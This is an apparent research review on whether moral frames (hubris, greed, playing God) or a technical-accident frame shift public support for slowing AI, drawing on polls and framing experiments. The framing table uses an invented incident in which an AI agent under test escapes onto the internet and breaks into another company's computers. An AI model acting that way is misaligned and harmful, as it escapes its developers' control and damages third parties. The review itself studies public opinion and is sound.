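# Hubris, greed and "playing God": does moral framing of AI risk change public support for slowing AI?

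## The four frames and what counts as a change in support

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are building systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians think this work is moving too fast to be safe, and they want governments to regulate, slow or pause it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by the autumn of 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

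People who argue for slowing AI have to explain where the danger comes from. They can explain it morally, by saying that the people building AI are arrogant or greedy, or have taken on a role that does not belong to humans. They can also explain it without blaming anyone, by saying that AI is a complex system, that complex systems fail, and that AI's failures could be very large. Both explanations fit the same facts and can support the same policy. Whether the choice between them changes how many people want AI slowed is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without a few terms from communication research and experimental statistics.

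### Framing

A frame is a choice of what to stress when describing an issue, which suggests what the problem is and who or what caused it. Framing does not require lying. A newspaper can attribute a hospital's long waiting list to an ageing population or to budget cuts, and both explanations may be true, but only the second will lead readers to blame a minister.

Sociologists use the word "frame" somewhat more broadly. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a study of how people make sense of AI, treat frames as "interpretive schemas that structure collective cognition", or a group's shared habits of interpretation. They also borrow from sociology the ideas of a "framing contest", in which rival groups each promote the frame that suits them, and "resonance", the fit between a frame and its audience's interests or experience. Because resonance differs between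 audiences, a frame that persuades one group may not persuade another. They also caution that listeners simplify what they hear. Told that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is coming and needs strict regulation, listeners may retain only that it is coming, which attracts investors and speeds up the work. Anthis and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism but did not measure it.

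Four frames matter for the question of slowing AI:

- The **hubris frame** is the message that AI developers are arrogant about what they can understand or control.
- The **greed frame** is the message that companies put profit or power ahead of other people's safety.
- The **playing-God frame** is the message that making such machines takes on a role that does not belong to humans.
- The **technical-accident frame** is the message that harm would come from faults in complex systems, with no wrongdoer named.

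Hubris, greed and playing God are all forms of the moral-transgression frame, which presents AI development as wrongdoing by people. In practice speakers combine them, and a speech about reckless billionaires may contain all three. They are still separate claims, because each needs a different rebuttal. Proof that developers can control their systems would rebut the charge of hubris but not the playing-God objection, which applies even to a machine that works perfectly. A charity that built the same system with the same care could not fairly be accused of greed, but it could still be guilty of hubris.

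### One incident in four versions

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions. During the test, the agent gets out onto the internet and gets into another company's computers. The incident and the four messages about it below are invented for illustration.

| Frame | Illustrative message | Cause | Blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
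| Hubris | "The developers were so sure they understood their agent that they gave it free rein, and it broke into another firm's computers." | Overconfidence | The developers | Outside checks on developers' claims; slower work until understanding improves |
| Greed | "The company rushed its agent through testing to beat its rivals, and the agent broke into another firm's computers." | Profit ahead of safety | The company and its executives | Fines, liability, rules that make haste expensive |
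| Playing God | "Humans have no business making machines with a will of their own, and one of them has now broken into another firm's computers." | The decision to build such machines at all | Everyone who takes part in building them | Stop building them |
| Technical accident | "Complex software fails in ways that nobody can fully predict, and a fault in a test let an AI agent into another firm's computers." | A fault in a complex system | Nobody in particular | Better testing, incident reporting, safety engineering |

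Every row describes the same break-in, but the messages suggest different remedies, and only the playing-God message leads directly to stopping. A reader who accepts the greed message might be satisfied with heavier fines and no change in the pace of development. A reader who accepts the technical-accident message might want more engineers and no delay, or a very long delay if the faults seem impossible to fix. A message could therefore make people angrier at AI companies without increasing their support for slowing AI.

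The table also shows why these frames are hard to test against each other. Only the greed message makes the factual claim that the company rushed its testing, which is a practical reason for concern as well as a moral one. If that message increased support the most in an experiment, nobody could tell whether the accusation of greed or the added fact caused the difference. The playing-God message also introduces the idea of a machine with a will, which may be frightening in itself. A clean test would keep the facts constant and vary only the moral judgement of them.

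### Seven outcomes

Researchers and pollsters have measured at least seven things as "support" or something close to it: worry about AI, support for developing it, regulating it, slowing it, pausing it or banning it, and willingness to act on any of these. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that what people think about a thing differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The vast majority of the questions in their database of AI survey questions from 2014 to 2023 concern what people think.

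Worrying about AI does not commit a person to supporting any policy. People can even grow uneasy about AI while using it heavily. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, yet Americans are far less comfortable with AI when it makes decisions about them. For the moral-transgression frame, anger may be a more telling measure than worry, because one would expect an accusation to make people angry.

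People can also want AI regulated without expecting it to do harm. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 42% expected AI's effects on the country over the next decade to be negative, while 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Even if everyone in the 42% wanted more regulation, at least 23% of the sample wanted it without expecting negative effects. A message could change people's views on regulation without changing their forecasts, or the reverse.

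Policies to slow, pause or ban AI run roughly from mildest to strictest. Slowing lets development continue at a lower speed, a pause stops it temporarily, usually until a set date or until a condition is met, and a ban stops it with no planned end. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked about more than one of these in the same survey. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. This drop is smaller than one might expect for a much stronger measure. The wording may partly explain it, because "until safety is proven" makes the pause sound like ordinary prudence, and "slow, heavily regulated" combines two policies that a respondent might want separately.

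More people tend to agree that AI is moving too fast than are willing to sign a petition, write to a legislator or change their vote over it. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported on a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

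### Measuring the effect of a message

A poll measures support at one moment. It cannot show whether a message caused any of that support, because people who have heard the message usually differ in other ways from people who have not. For example, readers of articles about corporate greed may have distrusted corporations before reading them.

Experimenters get round this by random assignment. Suppose 400 people join a study. A computer randomly picks 200 to read the greed message. The other 200 form a control group, which reads nothing or something neutral on another subject. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else. Both groups then rate the statement "AI development should be slowed down" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Any difference between their average ratings beyond what chance would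 produce is the effect of the message.

Say the control group averages 4.8 and the message group 5.1. Whether a gap of 0.3 is large depends on how widely people's answers vary, and the usual way of taking that into account is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average). If the standard deviation is 1.5, then

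d = (5.1 − 4.8) / 1.5 = 0.2

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that about 58% of people who read the message give a higher rating than the average member of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. At a d of 0.5, about 69% do. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

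With 200 people in each of two groups, the margin of error around a d of 0.2 runs from about 0 to about 0.4, so the true effect might be negligible or twice as large as it looks. Experimenters can test whether each message works by comparing it with a control group that sees no message. To test whether the hubris frame works better than the technical-accident frame, they have to compare those two groups with each other, and the difference between two messages is normally smaller than the difference between a message and no message. If the true difference were a d of 0.1, a study would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many experiments that are large enough to detect the effect of a warning about AI are too small to rank one warning against another.

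### American opinion in late 2026

Most adults in the United States already think AI is moving too fast, and any message about AI starts from that baseline. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the margin of sampling error as plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten adults also thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

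The figure has been stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas AP-NORC's three answers covered nearly everybody. Pew's shares for "about the right pace" (19%) and "too slowly" (2%) were well below AP-NORC's, while its share for "too quickly" was almost the same. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is limited evidence, but it suggests that people who are unsure would otherwise mostly say the pace is about right or too slow, and that the opinion that AI is moving too fast is fairly firm.

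Someone may think AI is moving too fast but not support a policy to slow it, because they think that nothing can be done or that other countries would race ahead. The September 2026 survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring support for a policy, and its headline result was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This matters especially for the playing-God frame, because its natural conclusion is that AI development should stop, which most Americans were not asking for.

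### The ceiling problem

High starting support limits how much a message can add, because only people who do not yet agree can be persuaded. If a message persuades a fixed fraction of them, the gain in support is that fraction multiplied by the share who do not yet agree. The table assumes a message that persuades one in ten of them and loses no existing supporters. The last column gives the approximate number of participants an experiment would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

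| Support before the message | Gain | Support after | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 points | 28% | 440 |
| 64% | 3.6 points | 67.6% | 2,700 |
| 80% | 2 points | 82% | 6,000 |

The message is equally persuasive in every row. It would look like a success in a test on an unfamiliar proposal that starts at 20% support. On the AP-NORC question about pace, its effect would probably be too small to distinguish from sampling error in a study with a few hundred people per group, and the study's designers might conclude that the message does not work.

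Rating scales have the same problem at the top end. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a May 2026 Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent. The 40% could not give a higher answer. If a message moved one in ten of the remaining 60% up one step, the average would rise by 0.06 of a step, which is a Cohen's d of 0.06 with a standard deviation of about one step.

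How far a message can raise support depends on how firmly the remaining people hold their views. The 36% who did not tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast may include many who nearly did. If opinion followed a bell curve and a message shifted the whole curve by a d of 0.2, support would rise from 64% to about 71%, a respectable gain. But if most of the 36% are enthusiasts with settled views, even the one in ten assumed in the table is a high estimate. The polls don't show which is closer to the truth. The potential gain also varies between groups. Labow put the share who say "too fast" at 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

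A null result on a popular outcome, such as regulation, is therefore weak evidence against a frame. Outcomes with lower starting points, such as support for a ban or the rank of AI among the issues that decide people's votes, offer a fairer test. The ceiling limits gains but not losses, so a message that strikes people as preachy or extreme could lose up to 64 points of existing support but gain at most 36.

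### Moral language already in circulation

Members of a control group read no message during the experiment, but they may have already seen the same frames in the news. If participants have seen the greed frame many times before, reading one more paragraph of it may have little effect. So it matters how common moral language about AI already is. Two studies published in 2026 are relevant to this question but don't fully answer it.

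Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 12,924 articles, 8,924 about AI and the rest for comparison, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles dated from January 2022 to September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two language models to extract the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. In the models' output, American and Canadian stories about AI leaned more towards greed, skepticism, risk, exploitation and bias than stories from the other regions did.

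That finding concerns relative emphasis and doesn't give a rate. The models had to supply a moral for every article, whether or not the journalist had moralised. Piper and Pearman also grouped some keywords into narratives of caution and of innovation, which together covered half of the articles. The caution keywords range from "justice" and "accountability" to "safety", "security" and "risk", so they cover the technical-accident frame as well as the moral ones, but they don't include "greed". Much of the regional contrast reflected the generally negative tone of North American coverage. North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once the analysis allowed for how negative the articles were. North American coverage of other subjects was more often negative than its AI stories.

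Anthis and colleagues studied discussion of AI outside the news as well as in it. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and held 57 interviews in 2021 and 2023 with people who work in AI. Social problems such as bias and job losses made up a larger share of the Twitter posts than of the news. The selection of topics they published includes Bias, Fear, Dystopia and Existential Risk, but none labelled greed, hubris or playing God. They don't report how often moral language appears overall, and neither verified accounts nor AI professionals represent the general public well.

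The main moral dispute that Anthis and colleagues identified in the interviews was whether to slow AI down or speed it up, so the policy question was already a moral one for these professionals. Yet they had great difficulty saying who was responsible for harm. They most often blamed the data, though some named the developers and others the people who misused the technology. One salesman of AI tools said of the many layers of borrowed components that "no one has full accountability or understanding of the whole process", which is close to the technical-accident frame.

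## Psychological studies of "playing God"

Critics accused scientists of playing God long before there were AI companies. In *Word selection affects perceptions of synthetic biology* (2011), Pearson, Snell and colleagues quoted an Italian bishop who called "pretending to be God" an enormous risk after researchers produced the first "synthetic cell" in 2010. Commentators now apply the phrase to AI, sometimes with the machine rather than humans in God's place. Part of the worry in RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) is that companies are heading towards a "god-like AI" and that charlatans could exploit people's faith in it.

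The main psychological evidence on the human version comes from Waytz and Young's *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019). They ran a series of studies on American adults to learn where negative attitudes to new technology come from and how to soften them. They did not ask about slowing AI, and their closest example was the autonomous drone. They prompted people to think about playing God and measured the effect on their opinions in only one study.

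### Seeing "playing God" and disapproving

In their first study, Waytz and Young recruited 164 people online and randomly split them into two groups of 82. They told one group that playing God meant acting as a "higher, metaphysical power" by interfering with nature or with people's lives. That group rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as cloning humans, counted as playing God, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (yes, definitely). The other group rated the same procedures from 1 (completely morally unacceptable) to 7 (completely morally acceptable).

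The correlation between the two sets of averages was −0.50, on a scale from −1 to 1. The more the first group saw a procedure as playing God, the less acceptable the second group tended to find it. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 19 procedures, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.78. Using separate groups stopped people from matching one answer to the other. But it also means that the result describes procedures rather than individuals, so it cannot show that the people who think cloning is playing God are the ones who disapprove of it.

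The second study dealt with that by asking 365 people for both ratings on four issues. The correlations were −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccines, −0.25 for autonomous drones that fire missiles and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. Drones are the closest of these issues to AI, and a correlation of −0.25 means that "playing God" ratings account for about 6% of the variation in moral ratings.

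Even that may be too high. Waytz and Young used a longer definition here, from the Oxford English Dictionary, which included interfering in matters "beyond the (appropriate) sphere of human influence". Anyone who agrees that drones do this has already partly judged them wrong, and the same person then answered the moral question.

People use "playing God" for more than meddling with nature. In a pilot study, Waytz and Young found that participants saw airline executives who conspire to fix prices as playing God but not as tampering with nature, while the reverse was true of carbon monoxide emissions from driving. So the phrase can cover abuse of power, which makes it easier to apply to large AI companies but harder to separate from the greed frame.

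People do not have to be religious to object to "playing God". Waytz and Young found that religiosity and belief in God did not explain the link between seeing something as "playing God" and disapproving of it. Religious belief may still affect why people object. *Playing God or just unnatural?*, an analysis of a 2010 survey of 32 European publics, linked weak believers' disapproval of synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) to the idea that it interferes with nature. Strong believers appeared to object on theological grounds as well. Weak and strong believers may therefore hear different arguments when a speaker accuses AI developers of playing God.

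### A scale of aversion

Some people mind the idea of playing God more than others do. To measure this, Waytz and Young wrote seven statements and asked people how far they agreed with each, from 1 to 6. Two are direct: that it bothers them when humans try to take on God's role, and that playing God is morally wrong. Four more are that:

- control is sometimes best left to a higher power;
- God should decide matters of life and death;
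- a non-human authority should govern some domains;
- some matters lie beyond human influence.

Waytz and Young scored the last statement, that humans should be free to intervene in everything, in reverse. Scores on the statements were strongly correlated, so the researchers averaged them into a single score.

In study 3, they tested whether the score predicted how 304 people would fund government agencies. People whose aversion was one standard deviation above average gave about 0.30 of a standard deviation less to the National Science Foundation. The score was unrelated to funding for six other agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Library of Congress, so high scorers were not just opposed to government spending. They gave more than others to the Department of Defense, which Waytz and Young had not expected. Their objection to science might not extend to AI that politicians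 defend as a military necessity.

The links with actual donations were weaker. In study 4, 275 people could keep a 30-cent bonus or give some of it to stem cell research or to a charity that works against gun violence. People with a higher aversion to playing God gave slightly less to stem cell research (a standardised coefficient of −0.13, compared with −0.30 for science funding). More than half of the participants kept all the money, and the result depends on whether the analysis includes 11 people with unusually large donations.

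In Study 5, Waytz and Young asked 306 people to divide 30 cents between two groups that fight vitamin A deficiency. One group produces "golden rice", a genetically modified crop, and the researchers told participants that this was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it. People with high aversion still tended to favour the other group, again with a coefficient of −0.13. The link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for politics, religiosity and belief in God together.

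### Why new technologies attract the charge

Waytz and Young suspected that new practices look like playing God because nobody has yet shown that humans can handle them. In study 6a, 494 people read brief descriptions of two scientific procedures. One was established and had known risks, while the other was new and reduced those risks. Participants rated the new procedure higher for playing God (3.36 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale) and lower for moral acceptability (5.08 against 5.26).

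These differences are small. Dividing them by the standard deviation of the ratings gives a Cohen's d of about 0.14 for playing God and 0.11 for acceptability. Waytz and Young report larger values, 0.42 and 0.32, apparently because they calculated them from a test statistic that grows when the same people rate both procedures. Participants rated both procedures well above the midpoint for acceptability.

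Study 6b, with 903 people, repeated the test and added a comparison with law. Half of the participants read about scientific procedures, and again rated the new one as more like playing God and less acceptable than the established one. The other half read about an established and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. They did not see either as more like playing God, but found the new one more acceptable (4.96 against 4.70). Waytz and Young explain the difference between science and law by saying that people see law as a human responsibility but believe that something higher than humans governs parts of nature.

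AI could fall on either side of that line. A program that screens job applications does work that humans already do, as a sentencing rule does. Creating a machine with something like a mind of its own may seem to be the role of God or nature, and the playing-God frame presents AI this way. If novelty does drive the objection, the objection may fade as people use AI, and most American adults have already used a major AI tool.

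### When people recall playing God

Study 7 bears most directly on using the phrase in a message, because it is the only one in which Waytz and Young had only some participants think about playing God. They randomly assigned 890 US residents to one of three writing tasks. One group described a time when they had played God, another described a time when someone they knew had done so, and the control group described making a meal. Everyone then rated the moral acceptability of the 19 procedures from the first study.

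Before collecting the data, Waytz and Young published their prediction that the reminder would make people more accepting, the opposite of what a campaigner might expect. People who wrote about themselves playing God gave an average rating of 4.06, those who wrote about someone else gave 4.04, and the control group gave 3.82. The two playing-God groups combined were more accepting than the control group (d = 0.20, p = 0.007). If the task had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

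Waytz and Young think that recalling an example of playing God makes it seem less new and less risky. The participants' examples fit this idea. Only about a fifth involved science. One participant remembered catching bugs in the garden as a child, killing some and sparing others. Another wrote about giving birth, and another about running a small business. Someone who has just described an ordinary experience as playing God may find it harder to see gene editing as outrageous.

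This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn people by saying that AI companies are "playing God". If the phrase reminds listeners of vaccines or in vitro fertilisation, which some critics condemned in similar terms and most people now accept, they may see the warning about AI as another false alarm. But participants in the writing task chose their own examples, many of them harmless, and nobody told them that playing God was wrong. A speaker who warns about AI chooses the example and tells listeners that it is wrong. The study shows that thinking about playing God does not automatically make people more disapproving, but it didn't test how people respond to an accusation of playing God.

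The study also has a problem with who stayed in the analysis. After the writing task, participants said whether they had been able to write an example, and Waytz and Young excluded those who answered no, as planned. That left 217 people who wrote about themselves, 208 who wrote about someone else and 318 in the control group. Nearly everyone can remember making a meal, so most of the 147 exclusions must have come from the two playing-God groups, which probably lost about a quarter of their members.

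Random assignment makes groups alike only if nobody leaves them for reasons connected with the outcome, and here some people may have. Someone who finds playing God appalling may be less likely to have played God, or less willing to say so, and may also disapprove of more of the procedures. Removing such people would raise average approval in the playing-God groups even if the writing task changed nobody's mind.

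For this bias to explain the whole effect of the writing task, the excluded people would have to average about 3.2, compared with 4.05 for those who stayed. A gap that wide, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, seems unlikely. But if the excluded people averaged only about 0.3 of a point lower than those who stayed, the effect would no longer be statistically significant. Waytz and Young say that supplementary analyses rule out the unequal group sizes as an explanation, though the averages in the main paper cover only the 743 people who stayed. Comparing all 890 people in their original groups would avoid the problem, because it would keep the benefit of random assignment.

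### From a correlation to a message

The earlier studies found that people who see a technology as playing God tend to disapprove of it, but this correlation doesn't show that campaigners can make people disapprove of a technology by telling them it is playing God. People may already dislike the technology because it seems dangerous or because they distrust the people behind it, and "playing God" may be their name for that dislike. Waytz and Young acknowledge that people may use the idea to justify a moral judgement after making it. The subtitle of *Playing God and tampering with nature* (Carter, Mankad and colleagues, 2021) similarly calls the two phrases "popular labels for real concerns". Repeating the label doesn't give someone who lacks the underlying concern a new reason to worry.

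Even if the perception does cause the disapproval, a message would have to change the perception first, and its effect on disapproval would be smaller than its effect on the perception. For autonomous drones, the correlation is −0.25. If all of that correlation were causal, and a message made people see drones as playing God by half a standard deviation more (a medium-sized effect), moral acceptability would fall by only 0.125 of a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that.

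A message might also work by reminding people of a belief they already hold. If so, the phrase "playing God" could be effective among people who score high on the aversion scale and do little for anyone else. To test this, researchers have to compare a message that includes the phrase with one that omits it. They have come closest to doing this with synthetic biology and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

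### Messages about synthetic biology

Pearson and colleagues gave 100 people one of two nearly identical descriptions of synthetic biology, one using "create" and the other "construct". Synthetic biologists had worried that "create" would offend religious people by suggesting a power that belongs to God. In the 81 responses they analysed, people who read "create" had a more negative view of the field than those who read "construct".

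Pearson and colleagues report a d of 0.30, but their test statistic implies a d of about 0.6, and the smaller figure looks like a correlation. A medium effect from one word is surprising, and the sample was so small that the true value could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.05. Unexpectedly, the word also seemed to affect less religious people more than religious ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study measured people's general impression of the field, and neither description accused anyone.

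*Framing Synthetic Biology* used an experiment within a national survey of Canadian adults to test the explicit objection that the technology is unnatural. The objection made people more negative only when opponents raised it and the application made it seem relevant, for instance by using genetic material from very dissimilar organisms. People who regarded nature as sacred or spiritual responded most. This suggests that calling a technology unnatural is effective only if some feature of the technology makes the charge seem relevant. AI contains no genes and crosses no boundary between species, so speakers would have to point to another feature, perhaps its imitation of a human mind.

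### Messages about geoengineering

Most of the geoengineering experiments concern solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Describing it as natural or unnatural has had mixed effects on support, even though few people have heard of it and their opinions should be easy to move. Mahajan and colleagues varied that description in a large US survey in 2016 and found no effect on support for using or researching the technology (reported in Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*, 2022). In Britain, people were more supportive after reading a comparison with natural processes such as volcanic eruptions (according to Bolsen, Palm and Luke, *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, 2023).

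The wording closest to "playing God" appears in an experiment reported in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019). One of its short news articles warned that "playing with the climate at such a grand scale could be disastrous". The experiment tested whether reading about geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions, and found that some frames can do that. It did not test whether the warning increased support for restricting geoengineering.

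Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) describes an experiment with Facebook posts that used much harsher language. One post called the architects of Republican climate policy "madmen" and solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse". Milder posts about geoengineering did about as well as ordinary posts about climate action. The harsh post increased engagement among conservatives and reduced it among liberals, the reverse of what one might expect from an attack on Republicans and oil companies. The researchers thought this might be because the two groups reacted differently to the ordinary climate post. Engagement is also a poor measure of support, since people respond to posts that annoy them.

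Bolsen and colleagues came closest to testing hubris and greed together. In October 2022 they divided about 2,000 American adults into four groups. All four read a short explanation of stratospheric aerosol injection, which means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The control group read nothing else. The second group also read about its benefits, and the third read a plain account of its risks, including droughts, damage to the ozone layer and misuse by foreign powers. The fourth read a more emotional text, which called the idea a radical scheme to "hack the planet" and said that oil companies might profit from "technofixes" for a problem they had caused.

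The table gives the change in average support on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group. The last column covers people who read only a neutral reminder before answering again five days later.

| Message | Support for the technology | Support for research | Support for the technology after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain risks | −1.04 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| Risks with "hack the planet" and oil company profit | −1.17 | −0.93 | −0.33 |

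These are large immediate effects, with a d of about 0.65 for the plain text and 0.73 for the emotional one. The plain text, which made no accusation of hubris or greed, produced most of the drop in support. Bolsen and colleagues compared each text only with the control group, but their published standard errors suggest that the emotional text's extra 0.13 points of opposition to the technology could easily be due to chance. Its extra 0.22 points of opposition to research is borderline.

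After five days, only the emotional text still had an effect. This seems to favor the moral language, but the result needs careful interpretation because what lasted was mostly concern about risk. People who read the emotional text were still more likely to think that the technology had dangerous side effects, threatened national security and would distract society from a permanent solution. Their belief that oil companies were promoting a false solution had initially risen by 0.65 points, but after five days it was no longer significantly above the control group's. The emotional text's advantage also disappeared in the half of the sample that first read that leading American scientists recommended research on the technology, where neither warning still had a significant effect on support.

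The two texts differed in too many ways for the difference in results to be attributed to the accusations. The emotional text also retold part of *Hansel and Gretel*, linked it to a medieval famine caused by volcanic eruptions, and replaced a diagram of reflected sunlight with a picture of an aeroplane. Any of these changes could have made it more memorable. Bolsen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of any one frame.

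The earlier experiment by Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland also suggests that plain risk information causes most of the drop in support. In July 2021 they randomly assigned 1,075 Americans to eight groups. One group read that some scientists feared solar geoengineering could change rainfall, cause famines and harm wildlife. Support for research fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale, though the message accused no one of wrongdoing. Another group read the same warning plus a paragraph saying that supporters and detractors alike would use facts selectively to serve their agendas. Support fell by almost the same amount, 0.88 points. That accusation was mild and aimed at both sides, so a direct attack on the technology's developers might reduce support more.

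These effects are all likely to be smaller for AI. In the 2023 experiment, the control group's average support was 4.08 out of 7, near the midpoint, and most participants were learning about the technology for the first time. Most Americans would learn less from a paragraph about the dangers of AI, and the ceiling problem would also limit its effect.

### No direct test on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding "playing God", "hubris" or "tampering with nature" to a message about AI changes support for slowing it. Researchers have tested a "Pandora's box" message about AI, but that image is about releasing a danger that nobody can take back, not about taking on God's role.

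The nearest evidence on AI is correlational. *God or the Machine?* (2026) considered aversion to playing God as one of three possible explanations for why people who are more religious see AI as a threat. The survey that measured this aversion covered 411 religious Americans, and its results suggest that moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may be part of the explanation. The survey left out non-religious people, so it did not test whether they share the aversion when the technology is AI. It also did not present participants with an accusation against AI developers.

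The word "God" might itself make people trust AI more. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş, in which actively thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI recommendations on films, financial products, dental treatments and the like. Accepting such recommendations is very different from opposing a pause in AI development. But a message that accuses AI companies of playing God also makes people think about God, and an experiment on the phrase would need to check whether that weakens the accusation's effect.

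## Experiments comparing moral and practical arguments against AI

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which American adults read moral or practical reasons to oppose either crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, the software that helps employers choose between job applicants. Both kinds of argument reduced support by about the same amount, but the moral arguments increased readers' moral conviction about the technology, while the practical ones reduced it.

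Moral conviction is the degree to which a person's attitude rests on beliefs about fundamental right and wrong, and moralization is an increase in moral conviction. A strong opinion can involve little moral conviction, as when someone is certain that a new stadium is a waste of money but doesn't think building it is immoral. Kodapanakkal and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), how much their position on the technology reflected their core moral beliefs and how much it reflected their beliefs about fundamental right or wrong.

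### The design and the messages

Study 1 had 2,151 participants and concerned crime surveillance. Study 2, with 1,590 people, and study 3, with 1,015, concerned hiring algorithms.

In the first two studies, participants read a neutral description of who uses the technology and what it does, with no mention of benefits or drawbacks. They then rated their support for its use, from 1 to 7, and their moral conviction. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to different messages and asked the same questions again. Because people's opinions vary widely from the start, accounting for each person's earlier answers makes the effect of a message easier to detect. Study 3 took place in a single session, so it had no earlier answers to compare.

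The control group read the neutral description again. Every other group read it with two additions, an account of the technology's drawbacks and a factual example of them:

- In study 1, one moral message was about harm, with words such as "misuse" and "damage". Another was about liberty and called the technology "intrusive".
- In studies 2 and 3, a single moral message combined harm with unfairness, using words such as "immoral", "harmful" and "bias".
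- In all three studies, the practical message said that the technology was expensive and inefficient, with words such as "costly" and "unfeasible".

### Effects on support and moral conviction

The table gives each message's effect compared with the control group, as Cohen's d. A negative number means less support or less moral conviction.

| Study | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
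|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crime surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring algorithms | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring algorithms | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

All the messages were persuasive. The effects may have been larger in study 3 because it ran in a single session, so its participants had not already committed themselves to an answer.

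The moral message did slightly better than the practical one in study 3, but the gap of 0.11 could easily be due to chance in a study of that size. A rough pooling of all three studies, using their published standard errors, gives moral messages an advantage of about 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.06. This is unusually good evidence that the two kinds of message work about equally well, because the three studies together could have detected a difference of 0.1.

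The gap in moral conviction is much wider, ranging from 0.26 between the liberty and practical messages in study 1 to 0.75 in study 3. The reduction after the practical message is less certain than the increase after the moral ones, because it was not statistically significant in study 1. Study 1's analysis of moral conviction was also exploratory. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had designed the study to test whether people respond best to messages that match their own moral concerns, and found no sign that they do. They then published their predictions about moral conviction before running studies 2 and 3, and both studies confirmed those predictions.

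Part of the effect in studies 2 and 3 could come from participants repeating the vocabulary they had been given. Someone who has just read that an algorithm is "immoral" may say that their opinion of it is a moral one. This explanation is weaker for study 1, where the messages relied on words like "damage" and "intrusive" and still increased moral conviction.

The moral messages were full paragraphs with examples. Kodapanakkal and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that used very brief moral and pragmatic messages and found no difference in moralization. An accusation as short as "playing God" might therefore not have the effect unless listeners already know the argument behind it.

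### Willingness to compromise

People with strong moral convictions tend to resist compromise, and study 3 tested whether moral messages have the same effect. Participants first rated two imaginary candidates for mayor who both shared their view of the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that departed from that view, while the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Participants then rated two managers who differed in the same way.

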